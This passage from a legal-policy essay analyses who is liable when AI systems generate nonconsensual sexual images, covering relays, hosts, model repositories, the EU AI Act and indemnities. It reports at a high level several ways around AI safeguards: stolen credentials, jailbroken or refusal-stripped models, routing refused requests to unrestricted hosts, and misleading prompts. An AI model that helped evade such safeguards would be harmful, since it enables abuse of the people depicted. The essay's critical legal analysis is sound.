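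The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. After Microsoft's filings became public in January 2025, suspected members began to accuse one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes one message alleging that a defendant sold access for over $100. Members of a group can be witnesses even if it keeps no reliable records, but their claims need careful checking because they may want to shift the blame.

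Microsoft dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but it remains free to sue again. In February 2025, it said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. There appear to have been no criminal charges or final judgment so far. The seizure disrupted the group, but there is no sign that any defendant has paid anything.

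Microsoft's machines generated these images, just as xAI's allegedly did in the Tennessee case. Microsoft is in a better legal position because it had safeguards, had not sold the group access, and went to court when it discovered the abuse. Running the computation connects a company to the image, but a plaintiff whose claim requires fault must still show what the company did wrong.

### Who "accesses" the supplier's computers

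Microsoft's main claim depends on the hacking law's ban on intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided who accesses the computer when a user gives the job to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, and then sued. In March, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

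The Ninth Circuit cancelled Chesney's order after looking closely at which computers were communicating. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (Masnick, *Ninth Circuit*, 2026). The court also drew on the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

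At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had offered a different comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity uses it to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. This describes an ordinary relay fairly well, though it turned out not to describe Comet. The Texas relay receives the app's request on its own machines, which then contact the host's machines using the relay's credentials. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, warns that connecting directly from a company's own systems changes the company's risk.

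A relay therefore probably does "access" its supplier's computers, and the remaining question is whether it has authorisation. A paying relay has it, while one using stolen credentials does not. The case of a relay that breaks its supplier's terms is less clear. In Van Buren (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use a computer system does not break the hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. On that reasoning, a relay that resells access against its supplier's terms is at first only breaching its contract. If the supplier closes the relay's account and tells it to stay away, and the relay comes back under another name, its position is much closer to that in Power Ventures.

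The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point, and it left other kinds of claim open. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents* (2026) suggests that companies will now rely more on their terms of service. The ruling may not be final, because Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

When the Ninth Circuit described an AI agent as a tool and its user as the one doing the accessing, it was interpreting one verb in one statute. Its reasoning also depended on where the act took place. The contact with Amazon came from the user's computer, whereas an image host generates the picture on the host's own computer. Both points weaken the argument that image hosts are likely to draw from the ruling, that an image model is also a tool and its user makes the picture.

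### AlienChat and the app developer's instructions

In the Tennessee case, the plaintiffs sued the company behind the model and left out the app. Prosecutors in Shanghai instead pursued the developers of an app, AlienChat, and left out the company whose model it used. AlienChat was an "emotional companionship" chatbot launched in 2023, and China Daily describes the underlying model as an overseas one.

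Police detained two developers in April 2024 after finding explicit content in the app, which had 116,000 registered users by then. Some 24,000 of them had paid for membership, spending a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to ComplexDiscovery.

In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced two developers of an AI chat app to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively, for producing pornographic material for profit. According to OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), the judges relied on the developers' deliberate changes to the prompts that guided the model. The developers had written the instructions that steered the model towards the unlawful content and had charged people for the result, so they could be guilty without owning the model or altering its weights.

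Both developers appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeals in January 2026 and adjourned to get expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). No decision has been reported yet. The experts will presumably have to assess how far the instructions caused the explicit replies, and how far the model would have written them without those instructions if a user had asked.

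If the users' own requests were enough to produce the output, the trial court's reasoning is weaker. That reasoning would also be harder to apply to a relay that adds no instructions. In a later case, a court in Zhejiang province sentenced six people who had modified an image and video model and sold what it produced, according to OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell* (2026). Those defendants were more directly linked to the output because they had changed the model itself.

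Erotic writing for consenting adults is generally legal in the West, so the offence does not carry over, but the same kind of evidence would be useful there. Standing instructions are written documents, often with a date and an author, and they are among the clearest evidence of what a company wanted from a model.

### What moves responsibility towards a relay

A relay that passes on requests unchanged has the best chance of escaping liability, so the women's lawyers will look for signs that the Texas relay did more than that.

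They will start by comparing the prompts the Englishman typed with those the host received. A relay that added the request for nudity is in no better position than an app that did so, and has much the same problem as the AlienChat developers.

Who picked the model also matters. A customer who orders an unrestricted model by name has made that choice, but many relays choose for their customers, usually to save money or time. A relay has a harmless explanation if it picks the cheapest available host, but not if it sends a request to the unrestricted host only after another model has refused it. In that case, the relay has a record of the refusal and has decided to get the picture made anyway.

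Relays mostly advertise to developers, so the relevant promises may be in technical documentation or a message from the sales team. Documentation that recommended the service for undressing apps would damage the relay's legal position more than any slogan about freedom. It would also make it harder for the relay to claim that it didn't know the app's purpose.

The possession claim in the Tennessee case concerns images that allegedly sat on xAI's servers before it sent them, so a company can face such a claim without keeping a permanent archive. Possession still requires knowledge, and a temporary copy that no one looks at is weak evidence of knowledge. A relay that keeps pictures for its own purposes is more exposed. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which accuses xAI of reusing abusive output to train Grok. But a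 relay with no records at all can't show that it passed the Englishman's requests on unchanged. It could keep records of the requests for this purpose without keeping the pictures.

Ignored complaints would probably be the most damaging evidence against the relay, as against the host. Only the relay can tell the host which app sent a request. The Wyoming plaintiff alleges that when xAI reported her stepfather's activity, it sent only the original, innocent photograph, left out the internet address he had used, and then failed to answer investigators who asked for it. If she is right, the company had information that could have identified him weeks earlier. A relay that received a complaint from one of the women and did not look up the account would have to explain a similar omission.

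### Splitting the damages

Suppose the Minnesota woman wins an ordinary negligence case against all three companies and the jury sets her loss at $100,000. Leaving the Englishman aside, the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the host, 30% to the app and 20% to the relay.

In Minnesota, a defendant normally pays only its own share. The host would owe $50,000 and the relay $20,000. The woman probably couldn't collect the app's $30,000 from the Seychelles, and she would bear that loss. But a defendant owes the whole award if it has more than half the fault, acted deliberately or took part in a common plan. If the jury assigned the host 51% of the fault, she could collect the full $100,000 from it. She could also collect the full amount from either the host or the relay if she proved that they had planned the service together, so her lawyers would have a reason to look for emails between them.

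German law is simpler for the victim, because companies responsible for the same harm each owe her full compensation, whatever their shares of responsibility. The company that pays then has to recover the others' shares from them. A German woman could therefore collect the full amount from the Dutch host. The host would then have to pursue the relay in Texas and the app's unknown owners for their shares, unless a contract between the companies had already settled who pays.

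## Deciding what a repository of downloadable models must do

The imaginary jury divided the fault among the host, the app and the relay. It left out the repository, which never received a photograph or a prompt but supplied the altered weights that the Dutch host runs. If the women write to the repository, it has to decide whether to delete the file. Deleting it won't affect the host's copy or the 80 images, so the repository's earlier decision to let a stranger publish the weights mattered more.

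### Why weights are hard to classify

Most of this discussion starts from *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), which analyzes sites that let users upload and download models. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model can be both content and a tool, which the law usually treats differently.

A model memorises some of its training data, so it can contain content. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt reproduces an illegal text, storing the weights is much like storing a compressed copy of that text, and Gorwa and Veale think the same rules should apply to both. Models also reconstruct information that no single training file contained, such as a biography pieced together from scattered posts. A repository cannot find this information by searching the training data, even if it has the data.

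Some criminal statutes may already cover model weights. British law on child abuse imagery includes data "capable of conversion" into an indecent image that looks like a photograph, and the American federal definition has similar wording. A compressed picture clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether weights do, because they produce different pictures for different prompts, though Gorwa and Veale are sure that some generative models would.

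Two copyright rulings in November 2025 show how uncertain this is. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because its weights stored no pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, since simple prompts got the models to reproduce them almost word for word. The courts applied different laws to different evidence, so both could be right. If they are, a repository has to know what people can get a model to output, which it can't learn by inspecting the file.

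Gorwa and Veale describe three things a repository could judge: what the uploader intended, how people have actually misused the model, and what the model could do. These resemble the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to check because it often appears in the model's name and description. Judging by capability would catch the most harm, but also nearly every good image model.

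A repository can delete a photograph it wrongly left up and prevent most further views, but nobody can recall model weights that users have downloaded. A modest check before publication may therefore do more good than very fast removal afterwards.

### Early decisions at Hugging Face and GitHub

Hugging Face, the largest general repository, had no policy for such cases in the summer of 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher, uploaded GPT-4chan. Kilcher had trained GPT-J on over 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, then let the model post there more than 30,000 times. After three days, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but offered to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser version. The staff later blocked all access, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

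The offer to disable the browser version was sensible, since that version let anyone produce abuse without technical skill. But disabling it would not have affected people who could run the weights themselves, and they were presumably the most able to automate the abuse.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently generated singing in Xi Jinping's voice. Its staff cited the licence of some underlying software, which banned "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the removal request had official backing. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had received similar requests from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove many of the projects worldwide. A rule against imitating anyone without consent would protect heads of state from satire as well as private women from sexual images.

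GitHub has also removed code too readily. In 2020 it took down a program for saving YouTube videos after the American record industry complained, then restored it and set up a $1 million defence fund for developers. In 2021 it deleted code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft's email software, although security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists. After protests, GitHub adopted a narrower rule covering attacks that use its own servers to deliver malware.

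GitHub now has a specific rule for AI, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, which bans projects that are "designed for" making sexual images of people without their consent, or that encourage or suggest doing so. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its owner configured and marketed it.

### What Hugging Face and Civitai allow now

Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2023. The site had more than 3 million models by September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The Digital Services Act's strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face's 18 million users worldwide are well below that, but the threshold can also count visitors without accounts.

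According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face's current policy, dated 10 April 2025, bans sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and all sexual content involving minors. It also bans models designed to break into computer systems or generate malicious code. Uploaders must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use their files to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas labels this clause as applying to Australian users. None of these clauses bans a model merely because it doesn't refuse requests. Hugging Face also reserves the right to act against other content, with consent as a "core value", according to ConductAtlas.

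Uploaders can put a model behind a form that requires people to accept conditions and give their contact details before downloading it, so the uploader knows who took the file. A separate tag, "not for all audiences", puts a warning page in front of the material, according to Hugging Face. The warning page keeps visitors from unexpectedly seeing something unpleasant, but it doesn't protect the women in the pictures.

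Civitai, a site for image models, used to be much more permissive. It banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could make them. Then its card processor cut it off, and users could no longer pay by card from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) had announced that the site would remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent, as a condition of talks with new payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in America and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a competitor, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure.

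Payment companies achieved within weeks what Civitai's own policy had not. But the ban they brought about covers a politician's portrait as well as a nude of a student, and the person who made the portrait cannot appeal to a court.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period of access before removing the files, and its users organised an archive. By July 2025 they had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's policy arguably banned them too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of other models there with explicit file names and the names of female celebrities. A repository that bans such files but doesn't look for them can't easily claim that it didn't foresee the problem.

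### How many such models there are

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 language models without refusals among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in total. This total may include repeated downloads of the same model by automated systems, so it is not a count of people. Downloads also varied widely between models. The tenth most popular had over 2.5 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total.

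*Uncensored Open-weight Models* found a similar total, 11,635 originals and repackaged copies. Its team collected 17,727 candidates through keyword searches and used an AI classifier, which discarded about 30% of them. The two totals don't confirm each other, because the studies covered different periods. The newer study is more useful on the trend. People published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after someone released a program that automated the work. The study also cites earlier research in which such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so many models labeled "uncensored" still refuse some of them.

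A simple search of tags gives a lower figure. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models that their uploaders had openly tagged as having no safeguards.

The best figures on models that imitate real people predate Civitai's ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected all 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Most were small add-on files that adjust a larger image model to reproduce one face. Uploaders applied the tag loosely, including to someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One of the 2,804 uploaders had published 975 models.

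The team also manually reviewed the names and descriptions of 15,349 image models on the two sites. They found about 2,080 models that imitated identifiable people, 96% of them women. Fewer than 200 of these models were on Hugging Face. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate images with the models, so they could not say how many would produce nudes. Only 77 of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", but uploaders had good reason to avoid a tag that would reveal they were breaking the rules.

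#### Models that run on the repository's own site

Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without downloading it. For pictures made there, the repository is much closer to an inference host. In June 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined popular Spaces (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). It used an AI model to read the Spaces' code and found that 3% checked their output for explicit images and none checked requests. The researchers then asked nine leading image-editing models to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did.

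They also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. Over a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73%, or about 790, were sexual. Some 650 of those asked to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and about 50 targeted a minor. The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That seems too confident, because they recorded no accounts and a few persistent users could have sent many of the requests, especially after getting an error. But even a much lower share would suggest that misuse is not rare.

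France's High Commissioner for Children reported the findings to the European Commission, the police and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). US Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what it had reviewed and removed, in a letter of 30 July published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She noted that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in safeguards but said it could not technically filter prompts or outputs across the site. This technical limit is a complete answer for downloads but a poor one for Spaces, where the company could refuse to run an image editor that lacks a filter.

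### Three uploads

Suppose the repository in the example, which has users in Germany, receives complaints about three files.

#### A general model with its refusals removed

The repository knows from the file's description that the refusals are gone, and from the statistics that some people will misuse the model, but neither identifies anything unlawful. If one of the women complains that someone used this model to make a nude of her, she has identified an unlawful picture, but the repository doesn't store it. Under the Digital Services Act, a complaint gives a host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, and possessing or sharing a general model without refusals is not generally illegal.

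The repository therefore probably has no duty under the hosting exemption to remove the file. In the United States, Section 230 probably protects it too, unless it worked with the modifier as EZ Lynk allegedly did with its software makers. The word "download" in Minnesota's law creates a further risk. The repository must still read the file's description. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyberattacks, but it left up others with similar marketing and did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently. Removing models based on their marketing is sensible, but treating similar files differently is harder to defend, because the Digital Services Act requires hosts to enforce their own rules diligently and objectively.

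Deleting the file would also achieve little, since repackaged copies would probably remain. A label and a download form would slow casual misuse a little while keeping the model available to novelists and security researchers.

#### An add-on that imitates a named woman

Here the repository's operator knows much more, because the file name shows that the add-on exists to reproduce one person. In December 2024, the board of EU privacy regulators used a model trained to mimic an individual's voice as an example of a model that cannot count as anonymous, and a model of the woman's face is no different. She can therefore rely on data protection law, and she can use the Russmedia judgment to argue that the operator should have checked for her consent before publishing the add-on.

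That argument is strongest if the page suggests sexual use, because the judgment concerned sensitive data. If the page shows her in a business suit, the repository could reasonably wait for a complaint. Once she writes that the file carries her name and that she never agreed to it, the repository doesn't need a detailed legal examination and should remove the file unless the uploader can quickly show consent.

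When a repository receives a complaint about a model, it should also check the uploader's other files. One uploader was responsible for 975 models, and handling complaints about such an uploader one at a time would leave hundreds of other women to find the models of themselves.

The file that imitates the politician's singing voice deserves different treatment. It also imitates someone without consent, but satire of the powerful has strong legal protection in Europe and America, and the likely harm is much smaller. A repository that treats both files alike will either fail to protect the woman or censor satire on a government's behalf.

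According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That creates a dated record of when the site learned of the file, which would help her in court, but it could also advertise the file to the people she is worried about. She would do better to write to the company's legal address.

#### A model trained on unlawful images

Suppose the third file's description suggests that its uploader trained it on child abuse images. The repository has reason to suspect a serious crime and should block the file at once. American law requires online services to report apparent child abuse imagery to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know of it, and to preserve the reported material for a year. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled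 whether weights alone trigger these duties, but sample pictures on the page could, and reporting carries little risk for a repository.

A repository that suspects a model can produce illegal material should not prompt the model to check, because generating the material could itself be a crime. Britain proposed in November 2025 to let authorised testers run such tests.

A mainstream model with contaminated training data is a much harder case. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 abuse images through links in a public dataset that the makers of Stable Diffusion had used. One early version of the model still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues looked. A few images among billions do not show that the model's makers wanted them there, or that anyone can get them back out. I would guess most lawyers would say a repository could lawfully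 keep or remove the model. But the repository can no longer treat the problem as unknown, and a cleaner replacement makes keeping the old version harder to justify.

### What the AI Act excuses

Gorwa and Veale found in 2023 that model repositories fit neither of Europe's two big technology laws well. The Digital Services Act was written for social media, and the draft AI Act treated repositories as neither developers nor users. They might have counted as "distributors", but having to check every upload in that role would conflict with the hosting exemption.

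The final Act did not resolve this. Its definition of a distributor covers AI systems, so a site that stores only weights has a good argument that it isn't a distributor, and most of a distributor's duties concern high-risk systems anyway. Regulators can still order online services to help remove a dangerous product. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports the criticism that the EU's ban on nudification apps misses tools stored upstream. That is largely true of downloads but less true of Spaces, since the ban can cover public demonstrations on a web page.

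Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who releases a model as open source is exempt from the documentation duty but not from the other two. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share them without paying. Uploading the model to a repository does not by itself count as charging for it. The European Commission's guidelines also allow proportionate safety restrictions in the licence, so developers who include them can qualify for this exemption more easily than for the one in the Product Liability Directive.

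The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, presumably including those from what other people do with published weights.

#### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who alters a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties, though only for the alteration. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power that went into the original. They generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations, so a modifier needs at least

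10²³ ÷ 3 ≈ 3 × 10²².

Hawkins and colleagues cite a tutorial in which training an add-on takes 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. A card that performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second would do about 10¹⁷ in that time, roughly 300,000 times fewer than the threshold. Removing refusals also falls far below it. The people whose changes matter most to the women therefore have no duties under this part of the Act. The threshold makes sense for documentation, since there is little to document about a small change, but it is a poor measure of danger.

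So these rules don't apply to the modifier in the example. He is still subject to ordinary liability for what he did, and to the ban on nudification if he offers the altered model as a working program.

### Should responsibility reach the original developer?

The main argument for holding the developer responsible is that only the developer can take precautions before the weights are public. Anyone who publishes a popular model should also expect somebody to strip its safeguards, since about 338 new originals appear each month on one site. The developer gains reputation and customers from the release, while the women are harmed and may find nobody else to sue.

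Developers also keep more influence than they sometimes suggest. When Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025, Civitai withdrew Stability AI's main models from its image generator and removed nearly 6,000 pictures, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). A licence won't stop someone who has already saved a copy of a model, but a repository that wants to stay within the law will usually follow the licence.

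The developer in the example, however, published a model that refused such requests. A stranger deliberately removed the refusals, and a company then chose to sell the result. Making the developer pay for every such picture would punish it for acts it could not see or stop. Large companies could respond by keeping their weights private, and universities and small firms might stop publishing altogether. Huang argues that open weights spread AI's benefits beyond a few companies. He has a financial interest, because his company sells the chips that run these models, but many people without one agree.

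If a free program can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon, a developer who relied on them alone took a weak precaution.

The more defensible middle rule is to judge developers by the precautions they took before release, as the European nudification ban seems likely to do. A court should weigh those precautions against what the developer knew at the time. A developer should bear more responsibility if its image model could already produce realistic nudes and had only weak refusals to prevent it than if the model gained that ability from somebody else's add-on. The standard should also rise with each version. By December 2024, four months after the release of Flux, a popular family of image models, 44% of the new Civitai add-ons for it imitated identifiable people. This was visible on a public website, so the developer of a later model would have trouble arguing that it did not expect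 the same.

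## Writing terms of service that hold up

A developer's licence is only one of the contracts in the chain. The host has an agreement with the relay, the relay has one with the app, and the app has terms that the Englishman may have clicked through. Each company will have included clauses that try to make somebody else responsible, and some of these work much better than others.

### What a contract can and cannot change

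Companies can agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. The host can require an indemnity, which is a promise by the relay to repay any losses the relay's customers cause the host. The host can also reserve the right to suspend the relay, and it can forbid resale or allow it only if the relay imposes the same rules on its own customers. These clauses make it hard for the relay to sue over lost business if the host later closes the relay's account.

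The women never agreed to the terms of service, so the terms don't weaken their claims. Governments aren't parties to the terms either. Oregon and Virginia sued under their own consumer-protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*), and a user's promises to xAI can't limit a state's power to enforce its laws.

A contract also can't remove duties imposed by statute. A host can pay another company to run the filter that the EU's nudification ban may require, but if the filter fails, the regulator can still fine the host. The EU's new product liability rules expressly stop a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A customer's promise to take full responsibility doesn't excuse a host that knowingly helps to make child abuse images, and courts generally won't enforce a promise to repay someone for the cost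 of a deliberate crime.

### The terms of six large services

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compares the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat, using copies of 21 documents from 6 November 2025. Finding the right documents took some work because the link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page.

The team wrote a list of 59 questions, including who is liable for output and what happens to a user who breaks the rules. For each service, two people answered the questions separately. In 86 cases, out of at most 354 answers, the two disagreed or one had missed something, and over half of these cases concerned Copilot and DeepSeek. A team member with experience of legal terms then reviewed the documents again with each pair until they agreed.

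All six services made users solely responsible for the output and liable for it, particularly if a third party complained, and none accepted any liability itself. All six could suspend or expel users who broke the rules, but none explained which violations would lead to which penalty. Edwards and colleagues had earlier found that 13 providers divided risk in much the same way.

Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable because the output depends on the model and on standing instructions that users never see, and a user who gets a bad result can only change the prompt and try again. That is a good objection when someone asks an innocent question and receives a libel. It is much weaker for the Englishman, who asked for the pictures he got. He should be responsible for them, though not necessarily alone.

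One clause in Mistral's terms forbids customers to report a "serious incident" to an authority, except where AI law requires a report. Without that exception, the clause would require some customers to break the law.

The study records what the companies wrote, which may differ from what a court would enforce. It covers only consumer terms in the EU, so it leaves out the business terms that would govern a relay or an app, and it doesn't include xAI. The terms are now more than a year old. The paper's summary lists warranty disclaimers in all six sets of terms, but its text makes an exception for Google.

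European consumer law may invalidate some of these clauses. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Britain has a similar rule. But striking out a clause that holds the user responsible does not make the provider liable, because the user still has to prove a claim against the provider.

Business customers sometimes get better terms. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend many of them against copyright claims over output, provided they keep its safety filters on, which rules out an app that wants no filters. ConductAtlas' *xAI IP Infringement Indemnification Obligation* lists an intellectual property indemnity among xAI's enterprise terms. Neither promise would help an app sued by the women for invading their privacy, because both are limited to intellectual property.

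### Relays that say they control nothing

The large providers run their models but disclaim responsibility for the results. Relays more often argue that they never had control.

GMI Cloud, a general reseller that offers many companies' models through one website, takes this position in its service agreement, which describes the company as acting "solely as a technical intermediary" that "does not control, monitor, or assume responsibility for" the output. But other clauses give the company a good deal of control. It chooses which models to offer, uses a model to sort customers' prompts into categories, and may "screen, remove, edit, or block" any prompt it finds objectionable. It can also suspend a customer at any time, with or without a reason.

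The sorting does not by itself prove that the company knows what a particular customer is doing. Under the agreement, the company anonymises prompts for this purpose and does not keep them unless the customer has opted in, so it may learn what its customers do in general without learning that one of them is undressing women in images. The power to block prompts does not prove such knowledge either. But a relay that can sort and block prompts would struggle to convince a judge that it could not have stopped the Englishman after a complaint.

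The agreement also states that GMI Cloud is neither a controller nor a processor of the personal data customers send. Those two roles carry duties under the GDPR, and regulators assign them based on the facts, whatever the contract says. Passing on a recognisable photograph is itself processing, so a relay that handles photographs of German women for customers in Europe is likely to be at least a processor.

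GMI Cloud's customers may not "sell or otherwise transfer the access" they have bought. This clearly forbids using the access to run a second relay. It is less clear whether it forbids an app that uses the access to make pictures and sells the pictures. A relay that wants to know who its end users are should address the two cases separately in its terms, for instance by allowing apps but requiring each one to register and to identify a customer when someone complains.

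Alby similarly denies control in *AI that answers, instead of refusing*, its sales page for access to unrestricted models, saying "we don't run or control them". Alby may well not run the models, but it picks them for its catalogue, advertises that they don't refuse, and can suspend access for unlawful use. The women's lawyers would quote the advertising first. But the page also recommends the service for fiction and security research, which makes it harder to argue that Alby was inviting unlawful use.

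The page also makes customers responsible for what they do, while promising no accounts or identity checks. Without these, that responsibility is hard to enforce. A company that does not know a customer's name cannot send them a bill, and a customer suspended under one payment method can presumably return with another. The company may also struggle to show that the customer agreed to its terms.

### Where the loss lands

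Suppose every company in the example has the indemnity it wanted. The Englishman has promised to repay the app for any claim, the app has promised the same to the relay, and the relay to the host. A court then orders the app to pay the women $2 million, but the app has only $100,000.

The app can demand the full $2 million from the Englishman, but it will collect nothing if he has no money or can't be found. It can't pass the loss to the relay, because the app is the one that indemnifies the relay. Even if the relay had broken its contract with the app, a clause like GMI Cloud's would cap the relay's liability at one month's fees. The app's own promise to GMI Cloud would have no cap. The women therefore collect only $100,000 of the $2 million.

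Suppose they sue the host instead and win the same amount. The host pays them in full and demands $2 million from the relay, which has $500,000 of its own. The relay demands the same amount from the app and gets $100,000. The relay then pays the host $600,000, and the host bears the remaining $1.4 million.

| | Judgment against the app | Judgment against the host |
|---|---|---|
| User pays | $0 | $0 |
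| App pays | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Relay pays | $0 | $500,000 |
| Host pays | $0 | $1.4 million |
| The women go without | $1.9 million | $0 |

These figures ignore legal costs and other creditors, who would make the recoveries smaller.

An indemnity is worth only what the party that gave it can pay, so the host would do better to require something it can collect, such as a deposit or an insurance policy. If the app had a $1 million policy that covered the claim, the host's loss would fall from $1.4 million to $400,000. However, insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so an app with an "undress" button may be unable to get insurance, and the host should take that as a warning about the customer.

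### xAI's suit against Terry Wayne Harwood

xAI has tried to use an indemnity against one of its own users. On 14 July 2026 it sued Terry Wayne Harwood, who was already facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reports the central allegation: that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and minors to Grok and tried to turn them into explicit deepfakes. According to Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, xAI alleges that he opened several accounts and designed "misleading prompts" to get past its safeguards.

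In its 12-page complaint, xAI alleges breach of contract and asks the court to declare that Harwood broke its terms, bar him permanently from Grok and award xAI an unspecified sum. It also wants him to cover its losses if the people in the pictures sue. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reprints the indemnity clause, which covers any claim related to a user's "User Content or Outputs", including privacy claims.

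Stanciuc describes xAI's case against Harwood as apparently the first in which an AI company has sued a user over its own system's output. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 also named users, but they allegedly gained access with stolen credentials. Harwood allegedly had his own accounts, so xAI can rely on its terms of service.

The case went to Judge O'Connor, who is also handling xAI's suit against St. Clair. There appear to be no reports of a ruling since July, or of any answer from Harwood.

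#### Enforcement or shifting the blame

On the kinder reading, xAI is pursuing the person who, if the allegations are true, is most to blame: Harwood. A lawsuit might also deter people who expect nothing worse than a closed account. xAI presents the suit as part of a larger effort, and says that its reports of suspected child abuse material in 2026 led to at least 244 arrests, or roughly one for every 300 reports.

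Others see a company trying to pass its own liability to a customer. Deepfake Watch calls the lawsuit a patch for a bug. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users should answer for what they do with online services. He objects to this suit, though, because xAI built the tool and Musk had joined in the joke. He also found no sign that Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so xAI had no loss yet for Harwood to repay.

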